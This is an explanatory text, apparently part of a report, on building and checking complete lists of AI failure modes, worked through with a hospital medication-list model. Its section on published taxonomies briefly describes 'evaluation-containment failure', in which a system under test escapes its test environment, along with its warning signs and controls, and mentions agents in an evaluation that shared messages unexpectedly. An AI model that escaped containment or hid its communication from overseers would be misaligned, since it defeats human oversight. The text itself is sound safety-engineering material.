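When no single safeguard works against everything in a worksheet row, the analyst has to split the row, and the new rows can leave out failures that the original covered. If the hospital replaces "erroneous content" with "wrong dose" and "missing drug", the worksheet has no place for a draft that lists a drug the patient stopped taking last week.

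### Splitting a category and keeping the remainder

The analyst can prevent this by keeping whatever each split leaves behind, in this case the erroneous drafts with neither a wrong dose nor a missing drug. If *C* is the original category and the analyst has named the kinds *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, the remainder is

*R* = *C* without *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₖ.

Adding the remainder *R* makes the list complete, just as adding "other" would, even if the analyst chose the named kinds badly. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much harm failures in *R* can do. If *p* is the probability that a request produces a failure in *R*, and *s* is the worst harm such a failure can do, the expected harm per request from *R* is at most *p* × *s*.

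Naming the most frequent kinds of failure reduces *p* quickly, but it may not change *s*. If the analyst splits off "lists a stopped drug", the remainder is every draft that is wrong in some other way, and one of those could contain a fatal overdose. Splitting off "lists more than twice the largest recorded dose" is more useful. The remainder still includes wrong drugs, but any overdose of the right drug is now at most twice the largest recorded dose. A good split names the failures it removes and also restricts what the remaining failures can be.

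Engineers have based such splits on the type of output, pairs of labels, the hazards of the wider system and the vocabulary that describes the system.

### Splitting by type of output

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a plant's design. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted HAZOP to software and called the result SHARD, for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. The analyst starts with a diagram of the information that passes between the parts of a computer system. Each transmission should deliver a particular value at a particular time, and five guide words describe how it can fail to do so. The last two columns below apply them to the hospital's model, first with the whole list as one flow of information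 and then with a separate flow for each medicine:

| Guide word | Meaning | Whole list as one flow | Each medicine as a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Information never arrives | No draft | Apixaban is missing |
| Commission | Information arrives when none should | A draft that nobody requested | Warfarin is listed after the doctors stopped it |
| Early | Information arrives too soon | A draft made before today's prescriptions reach the record | Same as for the whole list |
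| Late | Information arrives too late | A draft after two minutes | Same as for the whole list |
| Value | Information is wrong | Any error in the list | Wrong dose, route or frequency |

For each guide word, the analyst records specific deviations with their causes, effects and existing protections. Pumfrey recommends working backwards from the system's outputs, since a computer can do harm only through them. If an output has no dangerous deviation, the parts that feed only that output need very little analysis.

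The method depends on how analysts interpret the guide words. Pumfrey first tried to settle this in advance with a table that gave more precise words for each type of data and means of communication. For example, "value" became "stuck at 0" or "stuck at 1" for a yes-or-no sensor reading, and "out of range" or "incorrect in range" for a numerical one. In the final version, analysts interpret the five words separately for each flow, with some extra prompts. Under "omission", for instance, they consider whether one transmission is missing, several in a row, or every third one.

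Pumfrey found no such extra prompts for "value", because wrong values are "so application specific". SHARD therefore helps least with the hospital's longest row. Longer generic lists have the same limit. Thieme and colleagues (2020) distinguish 29 failure modes of software, but a list that has to fit all software cannot name particular wrong values. Judging whether it matters that a medication list contains warfarin instead of apixaban takes medical knowledge.

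The hospital gains more from choosing a smaller flow. Pumfrey advises analysts to separate the items in a data structure if the receiver uses them for different purposes, as a doctor does with the entries in a medication list. The same five words then distinguish a missing medicine, an extra medicine and a medicine with wrong details, which all shared one cell when the list was a single flow.

Pumfrey doesn't claim that the list of deviations is complete. He writes that the deviations analysts think of will include some that cannot happen and "will almost certainly exclude some which are possible". His trials do suggest that the prompts help analysts find new problems. In one, a team of five spent two days on an aircraft subsystem that already had a complete hazard analysis. They got through only seven flows, but confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. In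 another, two researchers recorded 73 deviations in nine main flows of a braking system. This took about 300 hours, partly because they had to keep redoing the analysis as the design changed. One of them also worked alone, and tended to run out of ideas or get lost in detail. Pumfrey took part in most of these trials himself, and none of the trials could measure how many deviations the teams missed.

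Analysts have recently begun to apply HAZOP-like methods to systems that contain machine learning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, describes this trend as promising but technically challenging.

### Splitting by pairs of labels

If a model can only choose from a fixed set of labels, the analyst can list every wrong value. Salay and colleagues did this in 2019 with a version of FMEA for classifiers. Each failure mode pairs the true label with the label the model reports instead. A sign reader with ten speed-limit labels has 10 × 9 = 90 such failure modes.

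An engineer doesn't have to analyse all 90 separately. Suppose the limits run from 30 to 120 km/h in steps of 10. The pairs then fall into three groups:

| Reported limit | Number of pairs | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 45 | The car slows unexpectedly |
| Too high by 10 or 20 km/h | 17 | The car goes somewhat too fast |
| Too high by 30 km/h or more | 28 | The car goes much too fast |

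The groups are still complete, because each of the 90 pairs belongs to exactly one of them and a limit that is neither too low nor too high is correct. They also separate reading 80 as 50 from reading 50 as 80, which the automotive categories put in the same row.

This is relative completeness, meaning completeness only with respect to a stated model or vocabulary of the system. Here the vocabulary is the set of ten labels, which has no pair for a sign that the reader misses or for a limit that the reader reports where there is no sign. Adding "no sign" as an eleventh label covers both cases and raises the number of pairs to 11 × 10 = 110.

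A temporary sign for 35 km/h is still outside the vocabulary, because the reader has no correct answer for it. The analyst can add "a sign outside the set" as a true label that the reader can never report. That adds 11 pairs, one for each of the reader's possible answers, and brings the total to 121. Nobody has listed the signs outside the set, but the analyst now knows the possible answers to any such sign and can assess how dangerous each would be.

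The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of labels. A hospital that uses 1,500 drugs has 1,500 × 1,499, or about 2.2 million, ways to mistake one for another. Software can list them, but pharmacists have to supply the rules for grouping them, such as treating any confusion that involves a blood thinner as serious.

The pairs also contain no causes, so a tester can't tell from "50 read as 80" which signs to photograph. The analyst has to divide the pair further by the conditions in which the error occurs, and no fixed set of labels guarantees that the list of conditions is complete.

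### Splitting by the hazards of the wider system

Both of these methods start from outputs and work out the harm afterwards. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, start from the hazards of the system that contains the model. They consider only outputs that can put the system in a hazardous state, then ask whether the output was accurate and whether it was the kind of performance that the developers expected from their tests. The answers give four "hazard contribution modes", which they illustrate with vehicles and aircraft:

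| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | A car correctly measures its distance from lane markings, but they are old markings that no longer apply | Sensor errors make the edge of the lane seem farther away than it is |
| Unexpected | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, the best action according to its training, where the rules of the air require banking right | A car fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

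An ordinary FMEA would probably omit the two accurate outputs because the model worked correctly. Smith and colleagues include them by distinguishing three limits: how close an output must be to the right answer to count as accurate, what the requirements allow, and where the system becomes unsafe. An accurate output can therefore be unsafe, as can an inaccurate one that meets the requirements.

For the hospital, this method would remove harmless failures from the list, such as a vitamin tablet listed twice, even though that breaks the function statement. It would also add harmful outputs that satisfy the function statement, such as a tenfold overdose that the model copies accurately from the record.

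Because the two questions have yes-or-no answers, the four modes have the same vacuous completeness as the generic categories. Smith and colleagues say their description of the modes is "not intended to be complete" and offer it as a guide to thinking systematically about causes and effects. The two unexpected modes cover whatever is left over, because developers can't list the outputs they don't expect.

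Smith and colleagues suggest a way to deal with that remainder. They recommend handling expected hazards mainly by prevention, such as by including known dangerous conditions in the training data. For unexpected hazards, they rely more on monitors that detect unsafe outputs while the system is running, and on mechanisms that disconnect the model. These safeguards can work against a failure nobody has named, as long as the monitor can recognise the output as unsafe.

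The method is also hardest to apply there. Smith and colleagues assume that engineers can set safety limits for the wider system and derive limits for the model from them, but they don't say how. The hospital can set a maximum dose for each drug, but it can't set a similar limit for leaving out apixaban, because the danger depends on why the patient takes it and whether anyone else will notice the omission.

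The method moves the completeness problem from outputs to hazards, because the list of hazards also has to be complete. This may still be progress. A medication list can be wrong in a vast number of ways, but most of the harm comes from patients taking too much of a drug, too little, or a dangerous combination. Doctors can judge more easily whether a short list of harms is complete than whether a long list of errors is. Smith and colleagues give only illustrative examples, though, so there is no evidence yet about how many hazards analysts find or miss with their method.

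### Refining a vocabulary step by step

The most ambitious attempt to make a list specific without losing completeness comes from Peter Ladkin, the computer scientist who criticised the international guidance on AI and functional safety. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, how you know. He argues that common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA can't answer this.

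His own method is now called Ontological Hazard Analysis. The analyst writes the simplest possible description of the system, and the objects in it, their properties and the relations between them form a vocabulary. The analyst identifies every hazard that the vocabulary can express and decides what to do about each, then adds a little detail to the description, defines the old terms using the new ones, and repeats the process. If each description is precise enough, engineers can prove mathematically that it implements the previous one.

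Ladkin's group developed a way to confine any doubt about the completeness of the requirements to the first description of a system, which is short enough for people to check. They developed it on a mobile-phone protocol, which they first described as a queue with only two operations, adding a message at one end and removing one at the other. They then added detail in small steps until they reached the real protocol, and proved each step.

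Ladkin (2016) explains in a mailing-list message, *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, that the result is relative completeness. He advises analysts to state an objective criterion, show that they have identified every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what it does not cover. If *H*ᵥ is the set of hazards that the vocabulary can express, a thorough analyst can show that the list *L* contains *H*ᵥ. But a safety case needs *L* to contain all the real hazards *H*, so the developer must still argue separately about hazards that the vocabulary can't express.

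Analysts can go through every statement the vocabulary can express only if there aren't too many. In *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin require the first language to allow only a finite number of statements with different meanings, few enough for engineers to judge them all in a reasonable time.

One of their examples, the German rules for directing trains on quiet single-track lines, meets this condition well. The main requirement is that two trains must not occupy the same section of track, except in certain special circumstances. This takes so few terms to express that Sieker could select the safety requirements by hand, and they are complete in the sense that no logically stronger ones exist. Sieker then refined them step by step into the outline of a computer program.

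*Case Study*, a book chapter, applies the method to a harder example, a car's communications bus, which carries messages between sensors, controllers, brakes and steering. A bus has no dangerous behaviour of its own, so the chapter covers failures instead of hazards. The first vocabulary contains the bus, the messages and the network controllers that connect each device to the bus. Applying HAZOP's guide words to these terms produces ten to thirteen kinds of failure, depending on how the analyst treats three doubtful ones. For example, a message can be lost, corrupted or delivered to the wrong controller, or the bus can deliver a message that nobody sent.

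Some of these have exact definitions from the start. A message is lost if a controller has sent it, the intended receiver has not received it, and it is no longer on the bus. Others contain terms that the analyst has yet to define, such as a message's "content". *Case Study, Continued* takes the analysis further:

| Level | What the analyst adds | Result | Kinds of failure left to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
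| 0 | Bus, network controllers, messages | First list of failures | 10 to 13 |
| 1 | Packets (parts of a message) and checksums (codes that reveal altered data) | Causes of a lost message | 9 |
| 2 | No new terms | Safeguards for a damaged bus | 7 |

At Level 1, the analyst finds that a packet can disappear in only three ways: the bus is damaged, two packets collide undetected, or the packet fails its checksum test, either because the data changed or because the receiver made a mistake. The undetected collision is a new kind of failure, which the analyst could not have described at Level 0 because the vocabulary there did not include packets. The example ends before the analysis of Level 3, which the reader has to supply.

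The chapters claim much less for the bus analysis than Ladkin's criterion of relative completeness would require, and they give no proof of completeness like the one that was possible for the trains. The stated goal at each level is to be "as complete as possible". *Case Study* reports that a hazard missed at one level tends to turn up at a later one, but admits that there are "no theoretical grounds" for this. The continuation describes failure analysis as thinking of as many failures as one can and writing them down. The analyst applied guide words to the vocabulary but did not go through every statement the vocabulary allows, and left some combinations as exercises.

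In their analysis of a car's bus, Stuphorn and colleagues combined 14 terms with 13 guide words to get 182 possible deviations, of which 59 made sense. But this vocabulary could express only about 32% of the deviations they had already thought of. They kept adding terms, and the share rose to 84% in the second round and 95% in the third, by which time they had 54 terms. A complete list of everything the first vocabulary could express would therefore have left out about two-thirds of the deviations they already knew about.

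Two analysts can also choose different vocabularies for the same kind of system. Stuphorn and colleagues start with a term for jitter (variation in how long messages take to arrive), but the first level of *Case Study* has no such term. A list that is complete relative to one vocabulary can therefore have gaps relative to the other.

Some evidence suggests that Ontological Hazard Analysis finds failures that other careful analysts miss. Ladkin recounts that the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that a hazard analysis in a book by Leveson was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied the method to the same example and found features that Jackson had also missed. This account comes from the method's inventor, and it gives no reason to think that Sanders found everything.

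### Sorting the hospital's 180 erroneous drafts

The hospital's medication list suits this kind of analysis because each entry in the draft and in the verified record has only four fields: medicine, dose, route and frequency. Software can match the entries by medicine and look for five differences: a missing entry, an extra entry, a wrong dose, a wrong route and a wrong frequency.

These five classes are complete relative to the record format. If no entry is missing or extra, the draft lists the same medicines as the record. If every dose, route and frequency also matches, the draft and the record have the same content. So any draft that differs from the record has at least one of the five errors. Listing warfarin instead of apixaban doesn't need a sixth class, because it is one missing entry and one extra entry.

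Unlike the generic categories, this list depends on the software accepting nothing from the model except these four fields. If the model could add comments, the proof would fail.

Suppose the team now reads the 180 erroneous drafts and files each one under its most serious error:

| What the team found | Drafts | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 60 | Wrong dose |
| Current drug left out | 50 | Missing entry |
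| Stopped drug listed | 40 | Extra entry |
| Drug listed twice | 20 | Extra entry |
| Another patient's drug listed | 4 | Extra entry |
| Six other kinds of error, each found once | 6 | Extra entry (4), wrong route (1), wrong frequency (1) |

The single row for erroneous content now splits into 68 extra entries, 60 wrong doses, 50 missing entries, one wrong route and one wrong frequency. The team can already use this breakdown to choose better safeguards. For example, software could address missing entries by listing every prescribed drug that the draft leaves out.

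The class "extra entry" is still too broad, because the drugs in it got there in different ways. To catch a stopped drug, the software needs the stop orders. To catch a drug listed twice, it needs a table of brand and generic names. To catch another patient's drug, it needs to check whose notes the model received. The team splits the class by origin into 40 drafts with a stopped drug, 20 with a drug listed twice and 4 with another patient's drug. Four drafts are left over. One lists a drug the patient refused, one a drug the doctors plan to start next month, one a drug the patient's mother takes, and one a drug from the patient's allergy list.

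The proof doesn't cover this second split. The record format determines what counts as an extra entry, but it contains nothing about where the entry came from, so a fifth origin could still appear. The hospital can still protect patients from the whole remainder with software that flags any drug in the draft that has no current prescription. This would catch all four errors without knowing their origin, but it would also flag genuine medicines that another clinic prescribed.

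The six errors that occurred once make up only 3% of the erroneous drafts, but rare errors can be more dangerous than common ones. One of the six listed the weekly methotrexate as daily, whereas several of the 20 drafts that list a drug twice only repeat a vitamin. If the team had given the five common kinds their own categories and put the other six drafts under "other", that category would have had a small *p* and the largest possible *s*.

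### What the record format cannot express

A comparison with the verified record can't show that the record is out of date. Suppose the pharmacist verifies a patient's record at 10 a.m., a doctor stops warfarin at noon, and the model produces a draft that includes warfarin at 2 p.m. The draft matches the record in every field, so the software finds no error.

The hospital can include this failure by adding the time of each verification and each prescription change to the vocabulary, a step like those in Ladkin's method. "Out of date" then means exactly that someone changed a prescription after the pharmacist last verified the record. Software can check for this before anyone signs the draft.

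Other failures need other additions. The format has no field for the date when a course of antibiotics ends, so a patient could keep taking them for months from a list that passes every check. It also has no field for instructions such as "stop two days before the operation", and it can't show that the pharmacist misheard the patient. The hospital can add a field or a check for each of these, but only after someone notices the gap.

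An analyst also cannot refine the description of the model itself. The bus analyst could break messages into packets because engineers had designed them that way, but a neural network has no such parts. The hospital can refine only its description of what surrounds the model, such as the records, the scanned letters and the times at which people change them.

### Free text and agents

The hospital's five classes depend on fixed fields. Suppose the model also writes a letter to the patient in free text, or that the hospital replaces it with an agent that can search files, send messages and run programs. Each way of splitting then loses something different:

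| Way of splitting | Letter in free text | Agent with wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of output | "Value" covers everything that the letter says | The guide words fit each command, but "value" covers every possible file, recipient and program |
| Pairs of labels | There are no labels until someone defines them | There is no finite set of actions to pair |
| Hazards | Analysts can name the harms but need a way to recognise them in text | Analysts can protect what they name, such as patient records |
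| Vocabulary | The number of different statements is unlimited | The agent can create things that the vocabulary has no words for |

For the letter, the hospital can recover some completeness by defining its own labels. For each drug, reviewers could decide whether the letter tells the patient to continue it, stop it or change it, or doesn't mention it. These four labels give 4 × 3 = 12 possible confusions per drug, few enough for an analyst to check them all. Reading "continue" as "stop", for example, is dangerous for apixaban. But the sentence "stop taking it until your blood test" fits two of the labels, and no label covers a false assurance that bleeding is nothing to worry about. The list of 12 confusions is complete only relative to the four labels, and the rest of the letter could contain almost anything.

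The hospital would find it harder to do the same for an agent. An analyst describing OpenAI's evaluation before July 2026 might have listed agents, tasks and target software. Since OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, the analyst would have had no reason to include a relation such as "reads what another agent has written". The analyst could then have checked every statement possible in that vocabulary without considering whether agents shared messages.

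Starting from hazards works best in this situation, because the things people want to protect change less than the ways an agent might damage them. The hospital can require that no agent alter a verified record, and enforce this with access controls, without listing the programs an agent could write. This approach covers only the harms the hospital has named, and the access controls have to withstand whatever the agent tries.

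The hospital could also limit what the agent can do. An agent with three commands that each accept only values from a fixed list has a finite set of actions, which analysts can divide completely into categories. Developers who can't accept such limits have to find out about the remainder another way, and most start with failures already observed.

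## Using lists of observed AI failures and estimating what they miss

Lists of observed failures have the opposite strengths to generic lists. Their entries are specific, because someone has seen each failure happen or has good reason to expect it, but nothing guarantees that the next failure will be among them. An analyst who uses such a list also needs to know how much it leaves out, but can't learn that by reading it.

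### How researchers compiled four published lists

Some published taxonomies of AI failures contain no observations. ECSS includes one in its machine learning handbook to help analysts fill in an FMEA. Besides the three generic failure modes in the handbook's pressure-control example, the taxonomy lists five input and output failures: too much data, too little data, an incorrect value, a value out of range, and a type mismatch, such as a 32-bit number where the software expects a 16-bit one. ECSS recommends following every branch "to find all known possible failure modes". The entries would fit any software, so the taxonomy is another generic list with extra prompts about data.

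ECSS also assumes that the training phase raises no safety questions of its own. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) assumes the opposite. It divides model development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists several potential failures for each. Under "collect data", for example, slow collection can leave a model trained on the wrong season. Under "validate model", a test set derived from the training data can give developers false confidence. The entries come from established machine learning practice, and each has a matching remedy. The hospital could use this list to look for causes, such as old discharge summaries that omit non-prescription medicines, which belong under incomplete data.

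Schmitt and colleagues suggest that teams use their template as a "checklist" to make sure they have missed no critical step. A year later, in *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) added two steps after applying the method to self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. One comes before all the others and covers the definition of the problem and the hazards of the wider system. The other covers how developers construct the correct answers or rewards that a model learns from. The 2025 checklist would not have prompted a team to consider either. The additions are a sign of a healthy method, but they also mean that completing the checklist was not evidence that the development process had no other weak points.

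The "AI-FMEA" table in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* has twelve rows, drawn from recent research and incidents. Each row gives a failure mode with typical causes, warning signs and controls. One of them is "evaluation-containment failure", in which a system under test gets out of its test environment:

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Typical causes | Reduced safeguards; an unintended route out; test targets that overlap with real ones |
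| Warning signs | Traffic that crosses the boundary; a change of privileges; probing of live systems |
| Controls | Checking targets; lists of permitted destinations; decoys that reveal an intruder; automatic isolation |

This row would have been useful to an analyst at OpenAI in June 2026, but the article cites the July attack on Hugging Face among its examples. Lists of observed failures often gain their most useful rows after the event. The article offers the table as a summary and argues that researchers now need better measurements more than another taxonomy. It doesn't estimate failure rates from incident reports, because the reports don't include how many tasks the systems completed without trouble.

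The most systematic of the four lists is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several language models work together. Six experts read 200 execution traces (logs of what the models wrote and did) from seven such systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The experts developed their categories while reading and ended with 14 failure modes, including step repetition and premature termination. The modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's specification or design, misalignment between agents, and failures to check the result or stop at the right time.

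To test the categories, three of the experts independently labelled the same 15 traces. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This suggests that trained people can apply the 14 labels consistently, although 15 traces is a small sample. It is not evidence that the labels cover the failures of other systems, because people can consistently apply a list that has large gaps.

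The number of modes also depended on how the researchers divided failures into modes. An earlier version of the study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, covered five systems and listed 18 failure modes in four groups. The researchers then examined more systems but listed fewer modes, presumably because they had merged or redefined some of them.

### How much the lists overlap

If independent teams kept arriving at the same entries, an analyst would have some reason to think that little was missing. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) tested this for MAST in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They sorted 397 failure records from the research literature and 1,196 from GitHub into 65 types. About 67% of the literature records and 63% of the GitHub records belonged to types with no counterpart among MAST's 14 modes.

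The exact share of failures that MAST misses is uncertain. Li and colleagues examined 50 failures one by one and judged that 39 of them (78%) could not be expressed in MAST, whereas matching by type had suggested 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. Every MAST mode had at least one counterpart in the longer list, although MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

Much of the gap comes from a difference in scope. MAST covers groups of agents that communicate with one another, while Li and colleagues also include single agents, broken connections to other software and faulty infrastructure. An analyst who applies MAST to a single agent with many tools may still find that it has no category for most of that agent's failures. Within the longer list, the failures from research papers mostly involve planning, reasoning and knowledge, whereas those from GitHub reports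 mostly involve tools and task execution. Li and colleagues caution that this difference may reflect what people in each setting notice and report, rather than what happens most often.

Some failures can't appear in a list because they don't occur in the material researchers examined. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) covers errors that arise when several agents use the same data at the same time. An automatic detector for one class of these errors found none in 600 of the traces published with MAST, which puts the rate in such traces below 0.61% with 95% confidence. The paper's explanation is that MAST's traces record conversations and tool use, while these errors occur in systems where agents share stored data. The MAST team would probably not have found this class by reading more conversations.

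Lists of much higher-level risks are also incomplete. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from researchers at MIT, sorts the risks in published documents into seven domains, such as misinformation, misuse by malicious actors, and failures of AI systems themselves. The average document covered 67% of the domains. Some documents covered all seven and others only one or two. The domains are so broad that a document can count as covering one by mentioning a single risk. The figure also doesn't account for risks that every document omits, because the repository can measure coverage only against risks that somebody has written down.

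Two people checking the same traces can miss different failures. *MASIF* (2026) examines "implicit failures", which occur during a run and may not show in its final result. A language model first labelled 1,828 traces, more than half of them from MAST's data. Two people then independently checked 45 of the traces. Together they found 21 further failures, but only five were found by both.

The small overlap suggests that more failures remained. Suppose each person found 13, which gives 13 + 13 − 5 = 21 different failures. The second person found five of the first person's 13, or 38%. If that person also found 38% of all the failures that the model had missed, there were 13 ÷ 0.38, or about 34, such failures. That leaves about 13 that neither person found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate would be lower if one person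 had found many more failures than the other, and higher if it allowed for both people tending to notice the same conspicuous failures.

### How well people judge what a list leaves out

Reviewers rarely have a second list to compare, so they usually have to judge whether the first one has serious gaps. A classic experiment suggests that people do this badly. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches, using the example of a car that fails to start.

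One version of the tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with three of those branches removed. Removing the branches did not make those causes any rarer, so the second group should have put all of those cases under "all other problems". For example, if the first group had put 40 cases on the three branches and 5 under "all other problems", the second group should have put 45 there.

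The mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems", but only by about half as much as they should have. People who were not mechanics fell much further short. The abstract of *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. It also reports that people judged a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two branches.

Both results suggest that reviewers are likely to give a residual category too little weight, because "other" typically has a single row at the bottom of a worksheet while the named failures take up many. They would also underweight "erroneous content" in the hospital's first worksheet, where it was one row out of four but contained 90% of the faults.

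Later researchers found the same pattern and tried to explain it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people do not fully transfer the probability of missing branches to "all other". These suggest different remedies:

| Explanation | What it means for a worksheet | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Reviewers can't easily think of failures that have no row | Ask reviewers to write their own list before they see the analyst's |
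| Ambiguity | Reviewers are unsure which row a failure belongs in, and may count it under a named one | Define each row so that two people would sort the same failures alike |
| Credibility | Reviewers trust that whoever drew up the list included everything important | State on the worksheet how the team compiled it and when they stopped |

The experiment did not test these remedies, which are inferred from the explanations. The experiments also concern cars, which mechanics know well, and the mechanics would have recognised a flat battery at once if someone had mentioned it. An analyst of a new AI system may have to allow for failures that nobody has seen yet, and there is little reason to expect the analyst's judgement to be better than the mechanics'.

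### The Good–Turing estimate

Counts of each kind of observed failure give some information about the kinds that are missing. If a team keeps finding kinds it has seen only once, there are probably more to come, but new kinds are probably rare if every known kind has turned up dozens of times. The mathematician I. J. Good turned this idea into an estimate in 1953, in a report on his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) gives the history.

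The Good–Turing estimate is that the share of future faults that will be of an unseen kind is roughly

*f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of faults seen so far and *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

To see why, suppose a team has collected *n* + 1 faults and sets one of them aside at random. That fault is of a kind absent from the other *n* exactly when its kind occurs only once in the whole collection. The chance that it is new therefore equals the share of faults in the collection whose kind occurs once. *Forking* (2026), a paper on how language models overfit, states this as an exact identity. If a fault is of kind *y* with probability *p*ᵧ, then

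expected number of kinds seen once in *n* + 1 faults ÷ (*n* + 1) = Σ *p*ᵧ (1 − *p*ᵧ)ⁿ.

The right-hand side is the expected share of unseen kinds after *n* faults. Each kind contributes its probability multiplied by the chance that none of the *n* faults was of that kind. A team with only *n* faults divides by *n* instead, which makes little difference once there are a few hundred faults.

Biologists and literary scholars have used similar reasoning. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how the statistician Ronald Fisher and two colleagues used counts of rarely seen species to learn about the unseen part of an animal population. A later analysis of the words in Shakespeare's works estimated that he knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in them.

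*The Statistical Compass* also warns that a slowing rate of discovery doesn't mean nothing is left to discover. Suppose a model has 100 equally common kinds of fault. The first 100 faults will reveal about 63 kinds, and the next 100 only about 23 more. About 13 kinds would still be unseen, and the next fault would have a 13% chance of being one of them, even though a team might conclude from the slowdown that it had nearly finished.

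The hospital found 200 faulty drafts among 10,000. When the team sorted the 180 with erroneous content, six kinds of error occurred exactly once. No other kind of failure in the worksheet occurred exactly once, so an estimated 6/200 = 3% of future faulty drafts will be faulty in a way the team has not seen. Since 2% of all drafts are faulty, that is 3% × 2% = 0.06% of all drafts, or about 6 in every 10,000.

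The figure of 6 in 10,000 drafts is safer to quote than 3% of faults. Suppose the hospital adds software that removes nearly all wrong doses, missing drugs and stopped drugs, leaving 50 faulty drafts in 10,000. The software would not catch most unseen kinds of fault, so their share of all faults would rise from 3% to about 12%, even though patients would be no worse off. The figure per 10,000 drafts would stay at 6.

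Both figures are rough because they depend on a count of only six. A true average anywhere from about 2 to 13 could plausibly produce that count, so the share could reasonably be between 1% and 7%. A guarantee that holds for any mixture of kinds is much weaker. According to a bound used in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the true share after 200 faults can differ from its expected value by up to about 15 percentage points, at 95% confidence. To reduce this to 1.5 points, the team would need 100 times as many faults.

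### Uses in software testing and on AI models

In 2018, Marcel Böhme proposed applying these methods to software testing in a framework called STADS ("software testing as species discovery"). It suits fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. Each newly discovered behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code that no earlier input has triggered, counts as a species. The Good–Turing estimate then gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new, which helps a tester decide when to stop. The program stays the same during the test and the tester knows how the tool generates inputs, but the estimate applies to those inputs and may not hold for those of real users.

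Researchers have recently applied the estimate to AI models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses it to link a model's false statements to facts that appear only once in its training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies it to the situations a model will meet in use rather than to its failures. It extends the estimate to include situations that occurred in the data too rarely to support a reliable answer, as well as those that never occurred. Engineers choose the threshold for "too rarely". The hospital could similarly estimate how many of its future patients will have a combination of treatments that appeared fewer than, say, five times in the 10,000 test records. A pharmacist could then write the lists for those patients, without waiting for the model to fail on them.

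*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to text that language models produce, where it is hard to decide when two items are of the same kind. Its software groups outputs by their wording, so it counts two statements with the same meaning but different words as separate items. More items then occur only once, which raises the estimate. The paper therefore treats its curves as upper limits on how much remains to be found.

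### Deciding what counts as a kind before counting

The hospital has the same problem. The team can sort the same 200 faults in at least four ways:

| How the team sorts the faults | Kinds seen once | Estimated share of unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Four generic categories | 0 | 0/200 = 0% |
| By the field that is wrong (missing entry, extra entry, dose, route or frequency), plus the three other rows of the worksheet | 2 | 2/200 = 1% |
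| The same, with extra entries also sorted by origin | 6 | 6/200 = 3% |
| Every fault described individually | 200 | 200/200 = 100% |

Every row uses the same model and the same drafts. The estimate of 0% for the generic categories is correct by definition, because every possible fault fits at least one of the four. The estimate of 100% for individual descriptions is also correct, since no two faults involve exactly the same patient, drug and mistake. Neither figure would help anyone decide whether the model is ready to use.

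The 1% in the table is wrong. The five classes are complete relative to the record format, so a sixth can't appear and the true share is zero. The estimate is based only on counts, not on what the team knows from the record format. It is useful only for kinds that the analyst can't list in advance, such as the origins of extra entries.

A team that chooses its categories after seeing the faults can produce almost any estimate. Four of the six errors that occurred once were extra entries, and the team could fairly describe all four as "drug without a current prescription". They would then count as one kind of error seen four times, and the estimate would fall from 3% to 1% without any change in the model.

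The team should therefore write down its rule before it reads the drafts, and should base the rule on safety. For example, it could count two faults as the same kind if the same safeguard would catch both. An unseen kind is then a fault that might get past every safeguard the hospital has, which is what the hospital wants to know about. The hospital has a good reason to count those four errors as one kind if it has already installed software that flags drugs without a current prescription. Otherwise, it should count them separately.

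Published lists usually suit this calculation poorly, because their compilers had good reasons to remove rare kinds. Li and colleagues added a new type from GitHub only when several records showed the same mechanism, and stopped when no recurring mechanism remained. This made their list tidier and more reliable, but a failure that occurred only once could not become a type. An analyst who applied Good–Turing to the finished list would find few kinds seen once and would underestimate what is missing. The original notes, made before anyone merged the categories, would be a better source.

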